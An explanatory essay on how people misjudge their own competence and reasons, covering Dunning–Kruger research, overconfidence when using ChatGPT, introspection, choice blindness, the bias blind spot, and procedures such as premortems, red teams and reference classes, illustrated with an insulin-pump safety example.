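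A study with thousands of people could settle this debate if it measured skill with separate questions and asked people how confident they were in each answer, as a percentage. It should include some tests on which low scorers mostly guess, and others on which they follow a wrong rule, as in Kruger and Dunning's card problems. McIntosh and colleagues accept that people who follow a wrong rule may be both incompetent and highly confident. The dual-burden account may therefore explain the card problems and Wheeler's lemon juice, but little of the pattern on ordinary tests.

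### Judging yourself when you use AI

People who work with a chatbot have to judge its answers as well as their own. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people the logic test that Jansen and colleagues had used, and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on every question. On average, they scored 13.0 out of 20 but thought they had scored 16.5. The people in the earlier study, who had no help, averaged 9.45.

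People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their test scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both this study and a second one. That correlation explains only about 4% of the variation in overestimation, and people who overrate their test scores may also overrate their technical knowledge.

The title of Aalto University's press release on the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, suggests that AI caused the overestimate. The second study gives little support for that. Fernandes and colleagues offered 452 people money for accurate estimates of their own scores and let only about half of them use ChatGPT. Those who used it guessed 17.1 on average and scored 13.3, while those who worked alone guessed 13.6 and scored 9.7, so both groups overestimated by almost four points. The groups were also equally good at telling their right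 answers from their wrong ones, although the ChatGPT users were more confident in their wrong answers (83 on a 100-point scale, against 73).

Much of the ChatGPT users' error may have come from overestimating ChatGPT. In the first study, they estimated that it would have got 17.7 questions right by itself, but it averaged 13.65. Most reported relying heavily on it, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. To estimate her own score, someone who does that mainly needs to know how often the chatbot is right. Fernandes and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. With a model that answered nearly every question correctly, the same guess of 17 could be too low.

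Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning–Kruger pattern vanished among people using AI, but that result depends on the statistical model. When participants in the first study are simply grouped into quarters by score, the lowest quarter still overestimated their scores by 4.5 points and the highest by 1.7. The pattern was weaker, but scores were also closer together because so many people submitted ChatGPT's answers.

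In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of this research, Koch (2026) argues that people using AI come to judge their own ability by the quality of what they produce with it. Some evidence supports this. In one experiment he describes, people's confidence in their own judgment followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and the effect lasted after the AI was gone. But people in the first ChatGPT study distinguished their own ability from the tool's. They thought they would have scored 11.6 without it, lower than the 13.6 guessed by people who took the test alone in the second study.

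Koch also describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students that shows why the distinction matters. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot performed 48% better while they had it, but later did 17% worse than other students on a test without it. A student who judged her mathematical ability by her practice results would have been badly misled.

People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 programmers working on 246 tasks in software projects they had known for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took them 19% longer when they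 could use it, with a confidence interval from about 2% to 40%.

These were experienced programmers judging work they had just finished. But none of them did the same task both with and without AI, so each had to imagine how long the other way would have taken, which is hard even for someone who knows the job well. METR ran a follow-up with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that AI now seemed more likely to save time. It considered the data unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI and either declined to take part or withheld some tasks. The first result is therefore weak evidence of how much current tools help, but it is still a good example of people misjudging their own speed.

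### What you can infer about your own competence

Feeling confident is usually weak evidence of competence, though confident people sometimes worry that it is a sign of incompetence. In the study by McIntosh and colleagues, people who ranked themselves higher tended to have higher actual ranks, with a correlation of 0.43. People with more doubts did worse on average, so self-doubt is not a sign of hidden expertise.

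A correlation of 0.43 means that self-rankings need a large correction. Suppose one of those participants puts herself at the 80th percentile, 22 points above the average guess of 58. If guesses are spread about as widely as true ranks, she should expect her true rank to be only 0.43 × 22, or about 9 points, above the true average of 50. Her best estimate is therefore around the 59th percentile. The figures will differ for other skills and groups, but the correction is usually towards the middle.

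People can judge their competence more accurately by using evidence that doesn't rely on their own judgment of their work, such as a marked test. A test shows what they can do without AI only if they take it without AI. Reading other people's work is less reliable. Kruger and Dunning showed low scorers grammar tests that were better than their own, and the low scorers' self-assessments didn't become more accurate.

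A student who applies the wrong method to all ten card problems may feel sure of every answer, so she has no doubts to show her which ones to check. The training study suggests that she could find such errors later by re-marking her old work after she learns a new method.

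## What introspection misses and other people can see

A student can learn from a marked test how good she is at card problems, but not why she chose her career or whether she is unfair to a colleague she dislikes. For questions like these, people usually rely on introspection, which means examining their own thoughts and feelings.

Philosophers have traditionally held that people have privileged access to their own minds. A woman with a headache knows about it directly, while her doctor has to infer it from what she says and does. In the strongest versions of this view, she cannot be wrong about what she is thinking or feeling, and nothing in her mind is hidden from her. In a weaker version, she can know her own mind better than anyone else can.

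The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in his 2011 book *The Opacity of Mind*, accepts that people have direct access to what they see, feel, imagine or say silently to themselves. But he argues that they know their own beliefs and decisions only by interpreting evidence, using the same mental faculty with which they interpret other people. A man who hears himself think "I must ring my mother" concludes that he has decided to ring her. He has more evidence than an onlooker, who cannot hear his inner speech, but he can still misinterpret that evidence. He doesn't notice that he is interpreting, so his conclusion feels like direct knowledge.

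Eric Schwitzgebel, another philosopher, argued in 2008 that introspection is unreliable even about present experience. People who look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side can't tell which card it is until it is nearly in front of them, yet many think they see most of the scene before them clearly. This may show only how little they can identify at the edge of vision, not how things look to them there. His example of anger is harder to dismiss. A man may look inward, sincerely deny that he is angry about doing the dishes, and be wrong, while his wife can see the anger in his face.

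### The reasons people give

Psychologists have mostly tested whether people know what causes their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Another 378 people, who compared four different nightgowns, also favoured the one on the right.

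Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, not by observing what went on in their own minds. Someone asked why they chose a pair of stockings, for example, might cite the knit because it seems a plausible reason to choose stockings. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, an outsider with the same ideas about stockings should give the same explanation.

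Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. Women read a job applicant's file and rated her in four ways. The researchers varied five facts in the file, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women then estimated how much each fact had affected their ratings. Observers who had not read the file guessed how each fact would affect their own ratings.

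| What the women rated | Correlation of their reports with the true effects | Correlation of their reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The women were right about intelligence, probably because everyone knows that good academic results make a person seem clever. They were wrong about the other three ratings, in much the same way as the observers.

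These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Each correlation rests on only five facts, so the 0.14 for sympathy could easily have come from a strong relationship or none. The true effects are also averages, so a woman who correctly reported that the coffee had not affected her would look mistaken if it had affected most of the others. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions were no better than the participants'. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective, and that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected.

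Philosophers also disagree about what the stocking study shows. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) considers three reasons a shopper might say "they were the brightest." The position of the stockings might have made them look brighter to her, in which case she is right about her reason even though the stockings were no brighter. She might think the interviewer wants a justification and offer a good reason for choosing stockings in general. Or she might confabulate, sincerely giving an explanation that isn't based on the relevant evidence. Bortolotti finds confabulation the most plausible, but points out that people who confabulate still know which pair they chose.

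*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the study tests whether people know what caused their decision, which is the wrong target for introspection. This may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether she took a job for the work or for the status, because she is asking about causes. She may be like the shopper, who wrongly believes she chose for the knit and doesn't know that an item's position could affect her choice.

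### Choice blindness

The stocking study can't show that any particular shopper was wrong about her reasons, since some would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to test individuals. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times with each person, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

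When researchers swapped the face people had chosen for the one they had rejected, people noticed only 13% of 354 swaps at the time. Including every swap that someone might have identified in an interview afterwards raised the total to at most 26%. People gave reasons for choosing the rejected face that were as confident and detailed as their reasons for real choices, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% believed that they would notice such a swap.

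Johansson and colleagues use the term choice blindness for people's failure to notice that what they chose has been swapped for something else. A Lund University dissertation, *Choice Blindness* (2006), describes a supermarket experiment in which shoppers tasted jam and smelled tea and detected no more than a third of the swaps. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of those between sad ones.

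All these figures depend on people speaking up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap but don't mention it. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a screen and swapped eight of the 30 choices. People mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. After learning about the trick, they looked through all 30 pairs and picked out 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, while wrongly picking about 3% of the other pairs. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures, a sign of surprise, even when they had not mentioned the swap. Ten people never mentioned a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

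Grassi and colleagues' evidence is weaker for faces, although they call it conclusive. In a second experiment, 23 people mentioned 60% of the swaps between faces. They later picked out only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, and wrongly picked about 9% of the unswapped pairs. Forgetting partly explains the 29%, since they also picked out only 53% of the swaps they had mentioned. If they remembered both kinds equally well, they had noticed about half of the swaps they didn't mention, which leaves roughly a fifth of all the swaps unnoticed. The 13% in the original experiment therefore probably understates how many swaps people noticed, but some choice blindness seems to be real.

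Eight of the ten silent participants said that they had made up reasons for pictures they knew they hadn't chosen. They were only going along with the experiment, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence that someone believes it.

### When people explain themselves accurately

People can report what drove their choices much more accurately when they choose by weighing up features they can see. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. The options differed in nine features, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. They calculated from the choices how much weight each person gave to each feature, then compared this with the weight the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films.

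About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those people. People were less accurate about how they had combined the features, such as whether they had used a shortcut.

Morris and colleagues also paid other people to study someone's choices and work out how much weight that person had given each factor. These observers were less accurate than the person who had made the choices, which suggests that people have some private knowledge of how they choose. Decision scientists had underestimated how accurate people would be about their own choices.

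This is consistent with the stocking study, because the researchers gave people a list of nine features and asked how much each had mattered, so people didn't have to identify the influences themselves. If being on the right-hand side of the screen had given a home an advantage, the questions would not have revealed it. People seem to know fairly well how they weighed the things they considered, but they often miss influences they would never think of as reasons. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept that people know more than observers do about their own feelings, plans and past, and about what they were paying attention to.

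### The bias blind spot

Pronin, Lin and Ross reported in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002) that people see biases much more in others than in themselves. In three surveys, people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. They also found that after a test, people thought their peers' self-serving explanations of their results were biased, but thought their own equally self-serving explanations were not.

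Pronin (2007) gives two main explanations, besides the wish to think well of oneself, for why people see bias more readily in others than in themselves. The first is that people judge their own bias by introspection, although they are usually unaware of bias when it affects them. A manager who has favoured a friend in hiring remembers thinking about the friend's experience and references. She doesn't remember thinking "I'll choose him because I like him", so she concludes that she was fair. Her colleagues can't inspect her thoughts, so they judge her by whom she hired. The second is that people believe they see things as they are, so they assume that anyone who disagrees is biased.

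*Developing the Bias Blind Spot* found the same tendency in children as young as seven. According to *Bias in bias recognition* (2020), adults thought others were more likely than themselves to let existing beliefs sway their judgment. In *Biases in ecological research*, scientists thought their own studies were at much lower risk of bias than other people's, and the gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career scientists.

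These ratings can't show that any particular person is wrong. Some people are less biased than average, and the senior scientists may have learned to run better studies. The error shows up only when a group's ratings are taken together, because most people can't be less biased than a typical member of their group.

Intelligence does not seem to help. In 2012 the psychologists Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots. Teaching people why introspection misses bias is more promising. In a 2007 experiment by Pronin and Matthew Kugler, people who had read about the influence of unconscious processes stopped claiming to be less biased than their peers, though this doesn't show that their judgments became fairer. The manager would learn more by asking what she would think of a stranger who had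 hired a friend on the same evidence.

### Traits and abilities

Other people have blind spots too, so their judgment is more useful for some traits than for others. In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire proposed that people should be the better judges of their own hard-to-observe traits, such as anxiety. Others should be better at judging traits that people badly want or don't want to have, such as intelligence, because wishful thinking distorts self-judgment. Her model refines the Johari window by predicting which traits belong in which quadrant.

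She tested it on 165 people, who rated themselves and were rated by four friends and up to four strangers. The participants then took a series of behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, while friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect. All three groups judged traits such as talkativeness about equally well. Averaging several friends' ratings cancels out some of their errors, which gives friends an advantage over one person on any trait. That advantage can't explain why people judged their own anxiety better than their friends did.

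Later studies of specific abilities had more mixed results. In *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018) compared self-ratings and peer-ratings with test results for 233 pupils aged 14 and 215 aged 18. Both the pupils and their peers could judge the pupils' numerical ability and creativity to some extent. For verbal intelligence among the 14-year-olds, peer-ratings were valid but self-ratings were not. *Believing in one's abilities*, which reviews this and related studies, reports that people usually knew more than others did about their own skill at handling emotions and relationships. So wishful thinking doesn't distort people's judgments of all their desirable abilities equally.

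In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, Zell and Krizan (2014) combined 22 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies, covering more than 330,000 people (Iowa State University, 2014). For abilities in general, the average correlation between self-rated and measured ability was 0.29. If the ratings and scores both follow a bell curve, then when two people rate themselves differently, the one with the higher rating is actually better about 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

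The correlation was highest for knowledge of a foreign language (0.63) and lowest for nonverbal skills such as telling whether someone is lying (0.09). A learner of Spanish soon finds out when a waiter doesn't understand her, but people seldom learn whether a stranger they trusted was lying. The correlation was also higher for specific questions than for general ones (0.28 against 0.18), so "How well can I shoot free throws?" is a better question than "Am I athletic?" It was only slightly higher when people rated themselves after taking the test (0.29) than before (0.27).

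Some of the weakness in the correlation comes from flawed measurements, such as supervisors' ratings of how well someone works. In the ten meta-analyses that gave both figures, correcting for measurement error raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35. A correlation also doesn't show whether people rate themselves too highly. If everyone overestimated their score by ten points, the correlation would still be perfect.

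### Whom to ask, and how far to believe them

It makes sense to trust yourself first about your feelings, your plans and what you were paying attention to, though a friend may see that you are angry before you do. The best way to judge an ability is a test with clear answers. Where there isn't one, several people who have watched you do the task are a useful check on your own opinion. If you want to know what influences your choices, experimenting is better than asking anyone. For example, a teacher who wonders whether she favours certain pupils can mark a set of essays without names and see whether the grades change.

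Other people often know more than they are willing to tell. Zell and Krizan note that people praise others freely to be liked, and that those who receive the praise tend to take it as a sign of ability. Criticism is harder to get. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments risked almost nothing by telling a researcher that she had shown them the wrong picture, and many still kept quiet. An employee risks much more by criticizing his manager's plan, so his silence is weak evidence that he thinks the plan is good.

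She will probably learn more from people who don't depend on her, such as a former employee or a colleague of equal rank. She can also make criticism easier to give by asking "Which part of my talk would you cut?" rather than "Was my talk all right?", which is easy to answer with a compliment. Asking people separately is best, because someone who has just heard a colleague praise the talk may not want to disagree. Even a frank colleague can only tell her what he noticed.

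## Procedures for finding what you have overlooked

People may miss a fault only because nobody asked them to look for one. Several procedures make them search deliberately, by going through their own memories, asking colleagues or checking the record of similar cases.

Suppose a company has developed a wearable insulin pump for people with diabetes. Its safety team has tested the battery, the seals and the dosing software, and is 95% sure that the pump will go five years without a safety recall. Nobody on the team has thought about flying. As an aeroplane climbs, the falling cabin pressure makes air bubbles in the insulin grow and push out more insulin than the wearer needs, which may lower her blood sugar too far. Researchers reported this effect in real pumps in 2011, but the team hasn't read about it.

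### Considering the alternative

One engineer can start alone, in a few minutes:

1. Write down the conclusion you favour.
2. Write down the best reason you can think of why it might be wrong.
3. Only then decide how confident you are.

She might remember that a patient fainted during the trial and that nobody found out why.

In the first experiment in *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), 73 volunteers answered ten two-option questions in the usual way, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For another ten questions, they first listed reasons for and against both answers. Listing reasons removed most of their overconfidence, except in answers they were at least 90% sure of. They also got about 70% of these questions right, compared with 63% of the questions they answered in the usual way.

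In the second experiment, 200 people chose an answer first and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Those who wrote only a reason against it became significantly better calibrated. Writing only a supporting reason made no difference, probably because people think of supporting reasons anyway. People who wrote one of each improved only slightly, and their objections often did little more than qualify the reason in favour. An engineer who writes "The seals held in every test, though we could have run more tests" has qualified her supporting reason in the same way. She would do better to write an objection that stands by itself.

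Some people find it hard to give opposing reasons. Of the 66 people whom Koriat and colleagues asked for only an opposing reason, 11 wrote mostly supporting ones. Asking for many objections may make matters worse. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either three or twelve thoughts about succeeding or failing in a real exam, and found that the effect of listing them depended on how easily they came to mind. An engineer who struggles to think of a twelfth reason why the pump might be dangerous may take that difficulty as a sign that it is safe. Two or three reasons are therefore probably enough.

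### Considering the unknowns

In *Known Unknowns* (2017), Walters, Fernbach and colleagues proposed asking people to list missing information instead of opposing evidence. Before stating her confidence, a person writes down two things she doesn't know that would help her decide. The engineer might write "I don't know why that patient fainted" and "I don't know how many people will swim with the pump on."

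Their first study tested for a link between thinking about unknowns and confidence. 134 students listed the reasons that made them more or less confident on three trivia questions, and later rated how much each reason concerned something unknown, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average confidence was 67.4%, but they got only 62.2% of the questions right. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 3 percentage points less confidence and 4 percentage points less overconfidence. But people who already felt unsure may have been more likely to mention what they didn't know.

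The second study randomly assigned 254 people to three groups. Everyone answered eight questions with four options each. One group wrote two reasons in favour of options they had rejected, another listed two pieces of missing information, and the third wrote nothing.

| What people wrote | Confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Reasons for other options | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
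| Missing information | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |

Considering the alternative led people to better answers without lowering their confidence, while considering the unknowns lowered their confidence. Both groups remained badly overconfident.

In the third study, 250 people answered ten two-option questions normally and then ten more using one of the two procedures. Walters and colleagues drew the questions at random from a large database, so they could not have picked unusually misleading ones. Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8. Considering the alternative reduced it from 4.5 to 3.4, which could easily be due to chance. Walters and colleagues call listing unknowns the more effective technique in their abstract, but the difference between the two techniques' effects on overconfidence was not statistically significant in either experiment.

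Walters and colleagues also report that listing unknowns lowered confidence only where it was too high. On four subjects where people were normally overconfident, such as the calories in food, overconfidence fell from 15.3 points to 6.8. On five others, such as the populations of US states, people were slightly underconfident and hardly changed (from −2.6 to −3.9). Lowering only excessive confidence would be an advantage over blanket advice to be less confident, but the evidence for it is weak. The two effects differed by 7.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 14.8, so there may be no real difference.

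Once the engineer has written "I don't know how the pump behaves at low air pressure", air pressure is a known unknown for her. Whether she can write that depends on what she already knows. Walters and colleagues distinguish retrievable unknowns, which a person would recognise as missing if prompted, from unretrievable ones, which the person would first have to learn about. The exercise might remind the engineer about air pressure if she knows that bubbles grow as pressure falls but hasn't thought of aeroplanes, but it can't do so if she has never learned about bubbles in pumps.

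The experiments measured confidence and accuracy, not whether anybody thought of something new, so they don't show how often people retrieve such things. Trivia questions also make gaps easy to name. Someone asked which of four cars has the largest engine can write that she has never heard of one of them, but someone reading the pump's test report would find nothing in it about aeroplanes to alert her to the gap.

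### The premortem

The engineer's colleagues may know things that she doesn't. One of them may have flown with an older pump and had trouble. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem to bring out such knowledge before a project starts. Collins, in *The premortem*, describes the usual steps, which the pump team could follow like this:

1. The leader explains the plan for the launch.
2. She tells everyone to imagine that the pump has failed disastrously.
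3. Each person writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including any that they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness.
4. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the leader, until they have recorded them all.
5. The leader goes through the list and changes the plan.

A premortem is most useful when the team has settled on a plan but can still change it. In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

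In 2007, Klein supported the technique by writing that imagining that an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%." Collins points out that the experiments Klein cited, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington in 1989, found only that people gave about 30% more reasons. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. They also found that describing an event as certain or uncertain mattered more than setting it in the past or the future. A leader should therefore say that the pump has failed rather than that it might fail.

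Later experiments mostly measured confidence. In 2010 Klein, Elizabeth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins had 178 students assess a plan for dealing with H1N1 flu. According to Collins, a premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Their confidence then recovered most after they had suggested solutions. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also reports that a premortem lowered confidence, in an experiment with 53 students. A fall in confidence is an improvement only if confidence was too high, and we can't tell from these ratings whether it was.

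*How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, 2018) provides the best evidence that premortems uncover neglected risks. As Collins describes the experiment, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to give a torpedo a new kind of fuse. Some teams held a premortem and others brainstormed, and a panel of experts rated their ideas without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also more likely to identify the dangers that had surprised people in the real case on which the exercise was based. The result needs repeating because there can only have been about 20 teams, but the experiment directly tested whether premortems help people find risks they would otherwise miss.

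*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports less encouraging results from a much larger sample, 2,345 people across four studies. Participants predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or prepared to solve anagrams. Those who did a premortem became less confident, but they tended to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were no more likely than others to do anything to improve their results. The pump team might similarly write "Patients ignored the instructions" and leave the pump as it was. For each cause, the leader could ask what the team could have done about it.

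Few trials have measured how plans turn out after a premortem. In field exercises in 2017, teams drawn from 52 Army cadets committed fewer fouls when they had done a premortem than when they had used the standard military method, and they took no longer. That is promising, but the exercises lasted only minutes, and the result may not carry over to something like a five-year plan to sell a pump.

Premortems can also cause trouble within an organisation. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used them in government, warn that the results may leak, and that participants may water down or delay a plan in a futile effort to remove every risk, so they held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. A company might be just as nervous about a written list of ways its pump could kill someone. But without a record, nobody can check a year later whether the team dealt with the risks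 it found.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

If everyone on the team still thinks the pump is safe, the leader could appoint a devil's advocate to argue that it is dangerous, whatever he privately believes. The others have to answer his arguments before they decide.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocacy with real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the experiment. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that she thought came from three other people, though the researchers had written them all. Two of the others agreed with her that the sum should be low. In some groups the third argued for a high sum, supposedly either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in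 both cases, so only his apparent sincerity differed.

The devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. In a 2001 follow-up, groups with a real dissenter produced better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate, even when the advocate was known to hold the view he was arguing for. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a lone dissenter makes it easier for others to disagree, even if he is wrong.

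These experiments don't show that a devil's advocate is worse than no dissent at all. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Among the 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to plan. Still, the pump team's leader should first find out whether anyone has real doubts, preferably by asking people separately. But even a sincere dissenter may be worried only about the battery, which the team has already tested.

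### Red teams and adversarial collaboration

A red team is a group whose job is to defeat a plan or break a product. The company could give outsiders the pump and its manuals, set them a goal such as making it deliver the wrong dose, and let them try anything within agreed limits. They should report to someone who can delay the launch.

Outsiders have found serious faults this way. In 2011 the security researcher Jay Radcliffe, who has diabetes, showed that he could interfere with his own insulin pump by radio. But we can't tell from single successes how many faults such attacks miss, and a red team of security experts might never think to test the pump on a plane.

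The organisation may also refuse to accept the result. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a huge American military exercise, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the simulated US fleet. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted his tactics, and he stepped down.

Adversarial collaboration is for people who already disagree. Suppose a doctor outside the company thinks that the pump delivers too much insulin. She and the engineers would:

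1. write down exactly what they disagree about;
2. design a test together, with a neutral person to settle disputes;
3. agree in advance which results would count against each side;
4. run the test and publish the results jointly.

Daniel Kahneman, who championed adversarial collaboration, used it to settle a dispute with Matthew Killingsworth about income and happiness. Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000 a year, while Killingsworth had reported in 2021 that it kept rising. In 2023 Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as the neutral party. They found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy 15–20% of people, a pattern neither side had reported before.

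That is a good example of two sides finding something both had overlooked, but the evidence for the method consists of cases like this one rather than trials comparing it with other methods. The method is also slow and can't begin until somebody disagrees. If the doctor hasn't thought of flying either, the joint test will probably leave it out.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Suppose that several patients in the pump's trial had unexplained episodes of low blood sugar. The team now has to choose between explanations, a task that intelligence analysts face constantly. Many of them learn a method called analysis of competing hypotheses:

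1. List the possible explanations across the top of a table, such as missed meals, faulty blood tests and a faulty pump.
2. List the evidence down the side.
3. Rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the explanations apart.
5. Add up only the negative ratings. The explanation with the fewest points against it is the most likely.

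The last step is meant to stop people from favouring an explanation because they have collected a lot of support for it. But *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) shows that it can lead to strange results. Suppose a faulty pump fits four pieces of evidence very well and one very badly (2, 2, 2, 2, −2), while missed meals have almost nothing to do with any of them (0, 0, 1, 0, −1). The method counts only the negative scores, so it ranks missed meals (−1) above a faulty pump (−2) despite the four pieces of evidence for the pump. It also doesn't prompt people to consider how common each explanation is to begin with.

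Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had just learned it and had to use it, while the others could work however they liked. The analysts judged which of four tribes a detained man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 clues, such as which languages he spoke. Those who used the method were better at judging how useful each clue was, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent with one another.

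*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), a second paper on the same experiment, reports that the trained analysts did not follow all the steps. The method might do better if people applied it fully, but an agency that trains its analysts should expect them to skip steps too. In another experiment, people playing analysts were no more accurate with the method than a control group. The layout may be part of the problem. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) found signs that putting the explanations down the side and the evidence across the top may work better.

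Karvetski and Mandel (2020) note in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that earlier tests used numerical evidence that participants could assume was perfectly accurate, unlike most real intelligence. The tribe experiment also supplied all four hypotheses, so it could not show whether the method helps people think of a missing one. The steps do little to help with that. If the pump team left low cabin pressure out of its table, rating the evidence would not add it.

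Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, think it is probably wrong to assume that an imperfect method is better than nothing, and they urge agencies to test such methods before adopting them. In the tribe experiment, Mandel and colleagues used an alternative that takes little effort. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to make them consistent and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. The pump team could do the same with its members' separate estimates, though averaging won't add an explanation that none of them considered.

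### Past cases and hazard checklists

So far the team has relied on what people can remember or work out. It can also look at what went wrong with other pumps. To use a reference class, the team would:

1. choose a set of similar devices;
2. find out how often they had the outcome in question, here a safety recall within five years;
3. start from that figure, and adjust it only for differences that the team can support with evidence.

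If 6 of the last 20 comparable pumps had been recalled, the team should start at 70% confidence, not 95%. Like the builder's record of past costs, this figure partly accounts for unknown unknowns without identifying any.

People can know such a record and still not use it. In the 1970s Kahneman was writing a school textbook with a group in Israel, and every member guessed it would take about two years. He then asked one of them, an expert on school curricula, how similar groups had done. The expert had also guessed about two years, but he recalled that about 40% of those groups had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's group took eight more years to finish the book.

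*Planning 101*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that past cases can also show where earlier projects got stuck. This may be more useful to the pump team than the percentage. Between 2005 and 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, the broader class of devices that deliver fluids into the body, and manufacturers issued 87 recalls. By reading such reports and the medical literature, the team could learn about the bubbles even if none of its members had heard of them.

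It can be hard to decide which devices count as similar. A team that wants a reassuring answer can leave out older pumps because their software was worse, and pumps from other companies because their seals were different, until only its own successful products remain. It is safer to choose the reference class before looking at the results, and to try two or three classes to see how much the answer changes. If no other device is closely similar, there is no good reference class.

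Hazard checklists contain questions based on past failures. The guidance that accompanies ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, includes a long list of such questions, one of which is whether the device is susceptible to its environment. Someone who considers that question seriously could well think of air pressure.

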